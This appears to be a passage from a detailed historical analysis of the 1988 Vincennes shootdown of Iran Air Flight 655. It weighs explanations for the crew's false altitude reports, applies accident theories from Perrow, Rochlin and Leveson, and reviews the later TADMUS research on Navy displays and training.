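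Much of this result comes from the filtering. By the last minute the airliner was above 12,000 feet, so any recollection that passed the filter had to be well below that or implausibly high. The result also depends heavily on the military-frequency talker's memory of 12,000 feet at 10:22. Without his entry, the correlation among the other eight is only about −0.46. Dotterway added the A-6's reading from the tapes and got −0.90, but another high figure at 10:22 was bound to strengthen the trend. One of the two entries she removed as out of place was the tactical information coordinator's own memory of 10,000 feet at 10 miles, although his reports were the ones that needed explaining.

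Four details in the record count against the idea that the crew were reading the A-6's altitude in the final seconds:

- The read-out that gave the A-6's altitude also gave its range and bearing. An operator would have had to overlook that the aircraft was 110 miles away in a different direction.
- The system dropped 4474 forty seconds after the FC-1 operator had selected it, which means no later than about 10:23:45. The coordinator's reports of a descent were only beginning then, if they had begun at all.
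- The coordinator remembered the change of number to 4131 and placed it somewhere beyond 30 miles. The log does not show him selecting 4474 again.
- At 10:24 the military-frequency talker broadcast a course of 211 degrees and a speed of 385 knots. Both were correct for the airliner, so he was evidently still reading its data at the time he remembered it at 7,800 feet.

These objections do not rule out a more modest version of the hypothesis. A single spoken report of "12,000 feet" at about 10:22 would have been enough to cause confusion, because the airliner was then at only 8,400 to 10,000 feet. Anyone who heard it and was then told, correctly, that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet would have concluded that it had lost height. This would explain why the talker remembered a peak of 12,000 feet at 25 miles, but not the coordinator's recollection, which included no such peak.

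There is little evidence that anyone spoke those words. Rogers's question appears in his later accounts but not in the inquiry's log, although officials deleted many entries from the published version. Dotterway found no testimony from the man at FC-1. For the sequence to have happened, the Spruance must have used a number from the Vincennes's block, in addition to the two mistakes by the Sides.

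Rogers told Dotterway that the track number was only one piece of the puzzle. Roberts wrote that Fogarty's team had been briefed about it, but her source was Rogers, who had also reviewed Dotterway's account of his interpretation. Their support therefore adds little independent evidence about the six steps, though Dotterway deserves credit for noticing the log entry. *The Vicennes incident*, a later journal article (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995), presents the exchange of numbers as only one possible explanation.

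### The altitude of a falling aircraft

Part of the discrepancy between the crew's accounts and the tapes may have arisen after the missiles hit. An air control supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and 6 miles away. When the first missile reached it, the aircraft was at 13,500 feet and 8 miles away. Seventeen seconds later the system recorded it at 12,000 feet, and 33 seconds after the hit, at 7,800 feet. The inquiry concluded that the supervisor had remembered the airliner as it fell towards the sea.

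The inquiry offered this explanation for only one witness, but it could apply to several more. Both talkers and the identification supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, and a fifth man remembered hearing the figure after the shot. According to a note in the log beside the civil-frequency talker's recollection, the system did not hold that altitude until after the hit. This is not quite right, because the airliner must also have passed through 7,800 feet while climbing, between 10:21 and 10:22. But it was then more than 25 miles away, and none of these men remembered the figure from when it was that far away.

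An operator who followed the track through the engagement would have seen its altitude drop by more than 4,000 feet in about 15 seconds. Because he thought he had just helped shoot down a diving fighter, he could easily have remembered the drop as part of the attack, especially after that evening's report gave the target's altitude as 7,800 feet.

The military-frequency talker's account shows how unreliable such memories could be, since he was wrong about speed as well as altitude. He recalled broadcasting speeds about 100 knots slower than those on the civil frequency, but the recordings show that at 10:21 he gave 353 knots and the civil warning gave 350. The simplest explanation for both mistakes is an error of memory, because the correct figures had been in front of him.

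This explains the lowest altitudes better than any other account, and it makes the witnesses' agreement less persuasive. But it cannot explain what anyone said before the launch. The tactical information coordinator did not remember 7,800 feet, and both he and GW described reports of a descent made while the aircraft was still flying. Conceivably, the whole crew misremembered when those reports began, but then GW's account of passing the warning to Rogers and Rogers's memory of receiving it would also have to be wrong.

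### Range mistaken for altitude

In one paragraph of its opinions, the inquiry suggested a much simpler error. In the excitement, the coordinator might have called out only the range, and his listeners might have taken it for altitude. Or he might have misread his display and swapped the two.

The airliner's range and altitude fit well with the explanation that the crew mistook one for the other. For most of the flight, the two figures were hard to confuse. At 10:20, for example, the airliner was 34 miles away at 6,160 feet. But the range fell as the altitude rose, and the two figures became similar just before the launch.

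| Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) |
|---|---|
| 34 | 6,160 |
| 29 | 7,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 |
| 16 | 11,230 |
| 14 | 12,000 |
| 12 | 12,370 |
| 10 | 12,950 |

If someone reads out an aircraft's range in miles as "eleven", "ten", "nine", listeners who expect an altitude in thousands of feet will hear that it is losing 1,000 feet per mile. Crist's endorsement gives exactly that rate of descent. The coordinator's testimony also fits this pattern, since he said he gave reports once a mile after 11 miles and remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. He also correctly reported that its speed was rising.

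This explains why the trouble started when it did, and why a man who had read his display correctly for six minutes suddenly made such a serious error. The slip was easier to make because the net was overloaded and because operators, the inquiry found, did not always use the standard form for their reports. The military-frequency talker, for example, said he had announced that the contact was "decreasing", which could have meant either its range or its altitude.

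The read-out made the slip harder to catch because it didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare the altitude with an earlier figure, and several men's earlier figures were too high. GW recalled 9,800 feet at a range where the aircraft was at about 4,000. Compared with that figure, even a correct reading of 7,000 feet at 29 miles would have looked like a descent.

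Confusion between range and altitude does not fully explain the reports either. The coordinator said he gave both figures, and anyone who heard both should have been able to tell them apart. If he had interchanged them, he would also have reported that the aircraft was getting farther away. The mistake also does not explain the reported altitude of 7,800 feet or the reported speeds of 445 and 450 knots.

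Confusing range with altitude is the most likely origin of the coordinator's reports, because it requires only one ordinary error and explains both the timing of the reports and the altitudes in them. The crew thought they were facing a fighter and expected it to dive, which helps to explain why nobody questioned the reports. A sudden climb would have puzzled them, and one of them might have looked again. The lower altitudes they gave afterwards probably came from memories of the aircraft falling. The reused track number may have added a false report of 12,000 feet at 10:22, but the other errors could have happened without it.

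### The missing records

A recording of the ship's internal nets would probably have shown whether the coordinator said "range" or "altitude", who first spoke of a descent, and whether Rogers ever asked about 4474. Without one, the only evidence on these points is what the men remembered days later, or years later in Rogers's case.

The console actions of the captain, GW and the tactical action officer are also lost, so nobody can tell whether any of them selected track 4474, or whether GW ever selected the airliner and had its rising altitude on his display. The log shows that someone on the Vincennes selected the wrong aircraft once, for five seconds, but it may have happened more often.

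The inquiry had no data tapes from any other ship. Records from the Spruance or the Manchester could have shown when the A-6 received its track number and how fast it was descending. The only recorded altitude for the A-6 is 11,900 feet, so the claim that it was descending depends on Rogers's account.

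## Whether the shootdown was a system accident

If the reports of a descent began when someone misheard a range as an altitude, the first error was small. Rochlin, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that no such error could explain the shootdown by itself. Navy tradition makes a captain responsible for everything that happens aboard, so the official inquiry asked whether Rogers had good grounds for firing, given what his crew told him. Rochlin thought it should have pressed much harder on how the crew came to give him reports that differed so much from the accurate data in front of them.

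### Control and management

Rochlin based his answer on a distinction he took from Martin Landau, a scholar of organisations. In Landau's sense, people can control events only if they have correct information and a proven model that covers every situation they will meet. They compare what the model predicts with what they want to happen, and adjust their actions accordingly. People who manage events accept that some uncertainty will remain, start from a rough model and revise it as they go. For example, an outfielder drifting back under a fly ball guesses where it will land and keeps changing the guess.

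In Rochlin's view, the Navy had equipped and trained the crew of the Vincennes to control a battle in which the only uncertainty would come from an enemy trying to deceive them. That assumption is fair on the open ocean, but over the Strait of Hormuz much of the uncertainty came from airliners whose pilots were not trying to deceive anyone.

Rochlin compared the Vincennes with American aircraft carriers, whose crews his research team had watched train. On a carrier, the tactical action officer gathers reports from specialists in air, surface and submarine warfare and combines them into one picture. Rochlin saw little sign that anyone on the Vincennes did this. The tactical action officer had become a source of information for others, and the captain was "an authority rather than an expert", whose main role in the air battle was deciding whether to activate the missiles. Both men relied on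 displays from equipment whose inner workings they could not see.

The complaint about the displays is well supported. The identification supervisor's control box did not warn him that it was still collecting replies from the airfield, and the "F-14" tag on the wall display did not show who had typed it or why.

The claim about the captain is weaker. The Aegis computers tracked a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, and it was the crew who identified it as an F-14 and reported that it was diving. Rogers was therefore approving his crew's recommendation, not the computers', and he had already refused them once, at 20 miles. He was also partly responsible for the lack of someone to assemble the picture, since he had given that job to GW and then added the radio reports to Bahrain. The comparison with carriers is uneven too. Rochlin acknowledged that his team had never been in a carrier's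 combat centre during real hostilities, so he could not know how well its officers would have kept track of events with a gun jammed and boats closing in.

The inquiry and the psychologists who testified to Congress both concluded that stress played a large part in the errors. Rochlin answered that stress, like confusion, is part of battle, and designers have to assume it. He found no evidence that the crew were under more stress than a ship in combat should expect. If they could not work under those conditions, he wrote, the ship was a failure as a weapon system, however well its machinery ran.

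Admiral Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense inquiry that Aegis had "performed as designed". Rochlin called the claim that Aegis worked correctly "perhaps the most misleading statement of all", and compared it to saying that the operation was successful but the patient died. They disagreed mostly about what counted as the system. Crowe meant the radar and computers, and the tapes support his claim. Rochlin included the crew and the rest of the ship, and that larger system plainly failed.

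Rochlin also made the bolder claim that without Aegis the shootdown might never have happened. This is obviously true in one sense, because the Navy sent the Vincennes to the Gulf for its Aegis system. His more interesting argument was that a crew with simpler equipment would have judged the aircraft better. He cited the frigate Sides as evidence.

### The argument from the Sides

The Vincennes and the Sides were in quite different circumstances. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Rochlin nevertheless wrote that the high-technology system had failed to identify the aircraft correctly "in precisely the same circumstances" in which the low-technology one had succeeded.

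The inquiry's figures allow a rough estimate of how close the aircraft would have come to the Sides. When the ship's crew detected it, it was 32 nautical miles away on a bearing of about 355 degrees, flying a course of about 210 degrees. The direction from the aircraft to the Sides was therefore about 175 degrees, 35 degrees off its course. If the aircraft had flown straight and the ship had stayed where it was, the aircraft would have come no closer than 32 × sin 35°, or about 18 miles, which is outside the range of a Maverick missile. The pilot could have turned, but Captain Carlson could watch for a turn before he had to decide anything. Rogers, by contrast, saw the aircraft getting closer on a nearly constant bearing.

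Carlson, the captain of a much simpler ship, still took the aircraft for an F-14. Specialists in his combat centre read its transponder correctly, but the information reached him too late. This closely resembles what happened on the Vincennes.

The Stark also fits the argument poorly. It was a frigate of the same class as the Sides, and a year earlier its crew had made the opposite mistake, failing to treat an attacking aircraft as a threat.

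Rochlin conceded that the Sides was a less valuable target and under less pressure, and suggested that Rogers felt more threatened because his ship was so expensive and so important to the defence of the Gulf. If he is right, the cause was the ship's value rather than the opacity of its displays. The two ships differed in equipment, position, workload and captain, and one incident is not enough to tell which difference mattered most. The comparison does show that an experienced officer with time to think could conclude from the information the ships shared that the aircraft was harmless.

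A second observer also gave little protection. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes how redundancy, the engineering term for a duplicate part or check, can backfire. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals at each joint of its boosters. Managers launched it in cold weather in 1986 partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed, but both failed. On 3 July Carlson was in effect a duplicate check, but his trust in Aegis kept him from voicing his doubts. His silence perhaps supports Rochlin's unease about Aegis better than the comparison Rochlin chose.

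### Perrow's criteria, one error at a time

An accident of Perrow's kind needs both interactive complexity and tight coupling. The errors on the Vincennes differ a good deal on both.

| Error | Unforeseen interaction? | Check that could have caught it | Time until Rogers turned the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed timetable entry, 10:17 | Slight: dark room, late flight, two time zones | A second reading | Nearly 7 minutes |
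| Mode II code linked to the airliner, about 10:20 | Strong: radio ducting, a parked military aircraft, a range gate left in place | The computers' record of replies | About 4 minutes |
| "Possible COMAIR" not followed up, about 10:21 | Some: the gunboats had the captain's attention | Two altitude readings, ten seconds apart | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Descent reported, about 10:23:40 | None needed | One look at the altitude | 20 to 30 seconds |

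The Mode II report comes closest to what Perrow described. Three unrelated things, the weather, an aircraft on the ground and the design of a control box, combined to associate a fighter's code with an airliner. This is also the least certain step in the sequence of events, because nobody could verify where the signal came from. If the crew did read another aircraft's data under a reused track number, that would be a second example, but the evidence for it is even weaker.

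Other interactions are better documented. The guns had no designed connection with aircraft identification, but when one jammed, the ship had to turn hard, and loose equipment fell around the men who were trying to identify track 4131. The voice net also became harder to hear as more people used it to follow events. The link was a shared room in the first case and a shared circuit in the second, and Perrow said to look for interactions in such places.

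The other errors in the table were much more ordinary. Crowe was right when he wrote that a crew cannot double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, but this crew needed to check only one or two.

Only the last of the four errors left the crew too little time for a proper check. The coupling was at first loose enough for the crew to correct the earlier errors, but they did not, and it tightened as the aircraft came closer until they no longer could.

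*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, summarises another dilemma Perrow saw in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small mishaps spread so fast that one person at the top must be in charge, yet only the people close to a problem understand it well enough to fix it. Under Rogers's command by negation, a petty officer's reading of his console could become the captain's understanding of the situation without anyone between them looking at the console.

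### Blaming the men, the captain or the screen

Many people at the time preferred the simpler explanation of operator error. When parts of the inquiry leaked in August 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the tragedy would damage Aegis, and that the blame had fallen on its operators instead. This finding suited the Navy, but it could still be correct.

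GW's testimony is the strongest evidence for it. He told the investigators he had come to realise that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these men, knew they were reliable and saw no reason to doubt them. As chief adviser on air threats, he failed at an important part of his job by not looking at his data. But Crowe, reading the same testimony, pointed out that watch teams train and work as a unit and must rely on one another. GW did what that training encourages. The check did not happen that day because of his lapse, but the ship's organisation had made so much depend on whether one busy man would think of it.

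The charge that Rogers was too aggressive also bears on coupling. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports Carlson's view that the gunboats may have felt threatened by the cruiser's helicopter and fired only warning shots. If he was right, the battle that took up Rogers's attention was avoidable. On 3 July, tight coupling depended at least as much on where Rogers had taken his ship as on the ship's technology, whereas Perrow treated it mainly as a property of technology. An Aegis cruiser fifty miles further from the airfield would have had about eight more minutes before the airliner reached it.

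Bad interface design has the most physical evidence of any explanation, since neither kind of display showed whether an aircraft was climbing. Dotterway described the same problem more generally, arguing that the shootdown came mainly from a lack of negative feedback, which she considered more important than stress. Negative feedback detects a deviation and counteracts it, as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets too warm. On the Vincennes, no person or device routinely compared what the men were saying with what the computers had recorded. Dotterway tied her argument to the doubtful theory that the crew had confused two aircraft, but without that comparison a misheard range could just as easily have gone uncorrected.

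### How the Navy bought the software

The reasons for the displays' design go back to the 1970s. Ding argues that the usual theories of accidents start too late, after a military has put a system into service. By then, designers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. He blames the waterfall model of development, in which a contractor writes down the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the software in sequence. The people who will use the software try it only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much.

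In his account, this makes accidents more likely in three ways. Awkward screen designs remain because nobody with experience using them objected early enough. Weaknesses that users would have spotted go unnoticed. When testing does reveal a problem, the contractor may not fix it because doing so has become too difficult.

RCA, an electronics company, won the main contract for Aegis in 1969. Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, who worked there as a systems engineer in the mid-1970s and had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. Jaffe said he had pushed for an indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and had even screamed at his boss about it, but lost the argument. As he remembered it, the Navy had only one meeting of a few hours to comment on the written requirements, and the officers who advised RCA had not operated such systems themselves.

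Jaffe told this story in 2023, long after the shootdown had made his indicator look important, and he may remember the argument as more one-sided than it was. But he also told Ding what the objections were. RCA's managers had said that the screen had little room, that operators already had too much to read, and that the radar's beam was too broad from top to bottom to measure a climb reliably. His supervisor added that the Navy had never asked for such an indicator. These objections were reasonable, but the one about the radar would not have mattered on 3 July, because the recorded altitude rose smoothly from one reading to the next.

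Whether the indicator would have saved the airliner depends on where the designers had put it. An upward arrow on GW's console would have shown at a glance that the aircraft was climbing, but he did not look. If the arrow had been on the wall display, beside the "F-14" tag, it would have been in front of Rogers every time he looked up.

Ding's other evidence concerns testing. On 26 July 1988 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, published a review of weapons testing that covered Aegis. Its staff did the interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot have coloured what they heard. They found that RCA's test site was on land, in Moorestown, New Jersey, and could not fire missiles. At the test ranges, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that a test was about to start when other aircraft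 left. Crews who practise this way get much more practice at shooting down an attacker than at deciding whether an aircraft is one.

The official account has a serious gap because the inquiry did not examine the designers of Aegis, and so could not find fault with them. By Ding's count, the inquiry's 153 pages mention Rogers more than 70 times and never mention RCA. The count measures attention rather than cause, and Rear Admiral Fogarty's job was to investigate a ship's crew.

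Ding understates what the crew could have done without new software. He argues that by the time sailors could train with Aegis, it was too late to fix the problems they found. That may be true of the screens, but a captain could have ordered, at no cost, that nobody report a change in an aircraft's altitude until a second man had read it. The waterfall model explains the missing arrow well and may explain the unmoved range gate, but it does not explain why there was no such rule.

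### Whether Perrow's theory can be tested

Hindsight makes it easy to find interactive complexity in the shootdown, and this is a general problem for Perrow's theory. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow defined complexity and coupling only vaguely and relied on examples. Engineers distinguish several kinds of each, such as coupling through time, data and control, and each kind calls for different precautions.

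Their second objection is that Perrow's predictions fail. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled technologies, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airlines have a very low accident rate. He placed manufacturing among the simple, loosely coupled ones, but oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The critics think he was wrong to classify whole industries, because the risk depends on how engineers design each system. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to notice and correct a mistake.

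The air traffic control example applies particularly well to the Strait of Hormuz. Flight 655 was under air traffic control, with a corridor, a transponder code and a controller who knew its identity. The Vincennes was a few miles away but had no working connection to that system, so its crew could not use the slack it provided.

Perrow had anticipated part of the criticism. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he might have judged a system's complexity partly from how often it had accidents, and wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity". He proposed that others apply the scheme, with stricter definitions, to systems he had not examined. The shootdown came four years after his book and could have served as a new case, but Rochlin and everyone since have applied the scheme to it knowing the result, so the same problem of circularity arises.

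A fair test would need to count the times when nothing went wrong, but the numbers are far too small. In the month before the shootdown, 28 other Iran Air flights made the crossing safely. If each had faced a 1 in 100 chance of being shot down by a ship, which is a very high risk, there would still have been about a 75% chance that all 28 arrived (0.99^28 ≈ 0.75). If the risk had been 1 in 10,000, that chance would have been 99.7%. A month of safe flights is therefore compatible with both a very dangerous arrangement and a fairly safe one, and a single disaster does little to settle whether it was bound to happen.

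Defenders of Perrow can reasonably answer that his theory may guide investigators even if it cannot predict accident rates. His critics partly agree, and call his identification of complexity and coupling a substantial contribution. But they read him as assuming that an accident starts when some part fails, whereas accidents in complex systems can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software registered a normal jolt from the landing legs as contact with the ground and shut off the engines. The range gate on the Vincennes is another, smaller example, because it stayed where the operator had set it.

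Leveson instead asks, at every level from the operator to the government, what should have kept the system within safe limits and why it did not. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, applies this approach to the accidental shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by American F-15 fighters in 1994. In the Vincennes case, the designers left out of the displays any indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the task force's standing order was to label every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. The commander in Bahrain agreed to an engagement he had no means of checking, and the ship's routine let an unconfirmed altitude reach the captain. Someone could have changed any of these before July 1988 without giving up Aegis, which is a strong reason to doubt that the shootdown was inevitable in Perrow's sense.

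## Displays and training after the shootdown

The officers who reviewed the inquiry asked for several such changes within weeks. Admiral Crowe and Defense Secretary Carlucci visited a mock-up of the Aegis combat centre at Wallops Island, Virginia, and watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown. In his endorsement of the Department of Defense inquiry, Crowe wrote that to their "inexperienced eyes" a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the vital data on the large screen displays so the captain and his main advisers would not have to keep looking from one screen to another. He also recommended that the Navy study ways to show on those displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The request was cautious, perhaps because he thought the false reports of a descent had probably not been decisive in the shootdown.

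Other proposals needed no new equipment. Rear Admiral Fogarty wanted to strengthen the anti-air warfare coordinator's post and relieve GW of his radio duties. Crowe wanted one of those two officers to confirm any report that changed the tactical picture when the captain was close to firing. He also asked for a formal procedure for designating targets wherever airliners flew, and for better discipline on the voice nets. General Crist suggested a programme to measure how stress affects people in the command centres of complex warships. He rejected a recommendation about the radio warnings to aircraft, because the task force in the Gulf had already issued a revised warning.

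Carlucci sent the report to the Secretary of the Navy for action on 19 August 1988. Crist's proposal has the best-documented sequel.

### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The Office of Naval Research, which funds the Navy's scientific work, sponsored the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, trace it to the loss of Flight 655, which they misdate to 1986, and to a suggestion in Congress that emotional stress had contributed. Johnston and Paris, researchers at a Navy training laboratory, also cite the attack on the Stark. The Stark's crew had failed to fire on an attacker, while the Vincennes's crew had fired on an airliner, so making officers quicker or slower to fire would have reduced the risk of one mistake but increased the risk of the other.

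The programme had an advisory board by 1988, and its main research ran from about 1990 to 1999. Its premise was weak, because nobody had established that stress caused the crew's errors. But much of the work dealt with memory, attention and screen design, which were worth improving however much stress had contributed. Morrison and colleagues thank a Will Rogers for his contributions but don't say whether he was the ship's former captain.

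The researchers tested officers in a simulator with six workstations modelled on an Aegis combat information center. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, in which many contacts appeared in a short time and several were hard to identify. In early trials with ordinary displays, experienced officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033. They misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and whether it was approaching or moving away. They attributed one aircraft's actions to another, and some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

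Several of these mistakes resemble proposed explanations for the false reports on the Vincennes. They happened in a laboratory, with nobody in danger, which makes it easier to believe that competent men could have made them in the Gulf. However, Morrison and colleagues do not say how often each mistake occurred, and the researchers had the Vincennes in mind when they began the programme. The trials therefore can't show which mistake the crew made in 1988.

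### How officers recognise a situation

The designers of the new display relied on the work of Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under time pressure. In Klein's account, such people recognise a situation as a familiar type, and that brings a workable response to mind. They seldom list and compare their options. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes for the child who may be following it, without considering alternatives. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

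Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, looked for this pattern in naval air defence. They interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were about understanding the situation, such as what an aircraft was or what its crew intended. The officers made all 103 either by feature matching, comparing what they saw with situations they already knew, or by story building, putting together an explanation that accounted for the facts.

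Morrison and colleagues, citing this research, report that feature matching made up 87% of the exchanges of information involved in assessing a situation, and story building 12%. When officers chose what to do, they recognised a suitable tactic about 95% of the time. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues published a paper on the subject, *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, in the journal *Human Factors* in 1996.

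These findings suggested that officers seldom needed a computer to rank possible actions. They mostly needed help seeing what an aircraft was doing and had done before. The percentages are somewhat uncertain, though, because they depend on what officers remembered and how the interviewers classified it. Someone explaining a quick decision afterwards may say "I recognised it" because it is a convenient description.

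Both of the competing identifications on 3 July also came from recognition. An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas during a gun battle resembled the Iranian fighters of 18 April. The officer who called "possible COMAIR" had associated the aircraft's slow climb with an airliner, using an altitude that the wall display did not show. If a display omits important features such as altitude, helping people recognise situations faster will also lead them to make mistakes faster.

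### The prototype display

Morrison and colleagues designed a display for the captain and the tactical action officer, using data that the ship's computers already held. They replaced numbers with pictures where they could. The second version of the prototype filled two touch screens, one of them largely taken up by a map. Its other main parts were:

- a side view that plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, replayed its path whenever an officer selected it, and marked where it and the ship could fire on each other;
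- an enlarged character read-out with an arrow for rising, level or falling altitude;
- a timeline of planned responses, such as warnings, which marked when each was due and whether the crew had done it;
- a list of the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, along with what was unknown and what an officer had to assume;
- a row of small read-outs for the most urgent tracks, which changed places as priorities changed.

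For Flight 655, the side view would have shown a line rising steadily from the runway. The list of evidence would have been less conclusive, with the military airfield, the closing course and the unanswered warnings counting towards a threat, and the climb and the absence of fighter radar counting against one. But the list would have reminded Rogers that he was assuming the aircraft carried a weapon, and he could have read it without asking anyone in air alley.

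The designers wanted to support the officers' decisions without making decisions for them. They did not fully achieve this, because the software calculated its own threat assessments and ranked the tracks by priority. Officers who tried the first version asked for a way to override both.

### Eight teams with and without the display

Morrison and colleagues tested that first version with eight expert teams, concentrating on the captain and tactical action officer in each. Every team played four scenarios, two with ordinary displays alone and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order so practice would not favour either arrangement. At set moments they asked each pair which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts judged whether the team had taken the actions the rules of engagement required.

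| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through | More |
| Critical contacts identified late | No difference |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More often |
| Threatening tracks warned or illuminated by radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer |
| Share of talk devoted to critical contacts | No significant difference |
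| Questions about ambiguous orders | Slightly more, not significant |

The three results given as "More", "More often" and "Fewer" were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. Observers checked once a minute where the officers were looking, and in 66% of those checks it was at the prototype. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They also asked fewer questions about speed, altitude and identification friend or foe (IFF) replies, the data that went wrong on the Vincennes.

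The evidence is weaker than the list of results suggests. The reduction in spoken exchanges was barely significant, with a test statistic of 2.16 against a threshold of 2.13. That threshold applies to 16 independent pairs of runs, but there were only eight teams, so each apparently counted twice. The researchers also could not measure the effect of each part of the display separately, so the experiment does not show whether the side view helped or whether the officers would have done as well with the altitude arrow alone.

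The experiment measured how often teams defended themselves against real threats, but Morrison and colleagues report no count of harmless aircraft that teams wrongly attacked, which is a more serious gap for anyone interested in Flight 655. A team that fired at everything could have scored well on defensive action. The officers rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but that was their opinion, not a measured reduction in errors.

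The researchers had predicted that teams with the display would wait longer before taking provocative steps such as issuing warnings, but they found no difference in how many tracks the teams warned or illuminated. Several of their experts said that a good commander might reasonably leave some aircraft unwarned. If so, these counts could not show whether the display had made anyone more careful.

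The scenarios also concentrated on air defence, whereas Rogers was fighting gunboats at the same time. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, a more recent study, comes closer to the problem of divided attention. Twenty-eight military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, some with an automated aid that prompted them to switch between tasks. They balanced performance and workload better with the aid.

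### Twelve officers without instructions

The teams in the first experiment had trained on the prototype and practised in two scenarios. In *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress decision support system*, Schmorrow (1998) gave the improved second version to 12 naval officers who had no training on it. All had stood watch in a CIC, and six had served on Aegis ships. Schmorrow asked them to complete 23 short tasks and to rate how easy and satisfying the display was to use.

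The prototype met his target for satisfaction but missed those for ease of use and task completion, which he had set at 90%. On ten of the 23 tasks, fewer than 90% of the 12 officers succeeded. None could find the range of available map sizes, which was a minor failure. More seriously, only six correctly identified which tracks were potential threats, and three could not tell whether a particular aircraft was close enough to fire its weapons.

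Before the tasks began, Schmorrow asked the officers what each part of the screen seemed to represent. Most mistook the side view of an aircraft's altitude and range for a report on their own ship's weapons. That view would have shown most clearly that Flight 655 was climbing. An hour of instruction might have cleared up the confusion, and all the officers thought the display would be a significant step forward. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that adding such a display to the Vincennes's screens would have been enough without practice in using it.

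### Training the whole team

TADMUS also produced several kinds of training. Johnston and Paris report that teaching people to work under stress, lead a team and think critically improved performance in experiments. A crew would have needed about 12 and a half hours to take all the courses, so the researchers chose a shorter set for the programme's last experiment. They had listed 35 learning objectives for decision making, 31 for teamwork and 11 for managing stress. They gave priority to decision making and teamwork, and did not make stress management a main aim.

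Johnston, Paris and Smith describe the plan for testing the display and training in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. Each team had six members, including a captain, an anti-air warfare coordinator, a tactical information coordinator and an identification supervisor, all posts that mattered on the Vincennes. The members were students at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, and all had experience at sea. Eight teams would use ordinary simulated consoles. Another eight would also receive training, and their captains and tactical action officers would use the prototype display. All the teams would face four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf.

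The training lasted about five and a half hours. It began with a computer course on making decisions, followed by a short workshop on teamwork. The team then ran a scenario, replayed it on the prototype and discussed what each member had done well or badly. After a second scenario, the student acting as captain led the discussion.

An instructor could pause the replay at difficult moments. For example, the rules required officers to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but near a coast an attacker could often fire before leaving that airspace. Teams could decide in advance how to handle such a case, instead of working it out with a minute left to act.

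This training addressed a weakness that a better screen could not remove, since GW had the correct altitude available but trusted his colleagues instead. A crew that regularly reviewed its own reports might have noticed in an exercise that nobody was checking them. The training also comes closest to meeting Crowe's request for confirmation of important reports, although practising teamwork is not the same as requiring a second reading before a captain fires.

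The experiment could not fully separate the effects of the display from those of the training, because the teams with the display also received the training. Five teams had used the display without the training in 1998, which allowed a partial comparison, but the researchers had run those trials mainly to refine their methods. Only four teams had completed the experiment when Johnston and colleagues published the plan in June 1999, so their paper supports the reasoning for combining the display and training but does not show that the combination worked.

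### What reached the ships

| Proposal in 1988 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Revise the radio warnings | The task force had done so by 5 August 1988 |
| Study stress in command centres | TADMUS, with its main research from about 1990 to 1999 |
| Put vital data on the wall displays | New wall displays on Aegis cruisers and destroyers by 2001, but unclear how far they separated vital data from the rest |
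| Show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending | An arrow on the TADMUS prototype by 1996; no clear evidence of one on ships' wall displays |
| Confirm important reports near the firing point | Related team training in the 1990s; no clear evidence of a general rule |

In 1996, Morrison and colleagues still described the altitude arrow as unique to their prototype, and wrote that officers using conventional systems had to infer the altitude trend themselves. So eight years after Crowe's recommendation, the Navy's ordinary displays still had the defect he had noticed. Schmorrow expected the Navy to test the prototype formally aboard a ship in 1999, but a planned test is poor evidence that crews ever used it in service.

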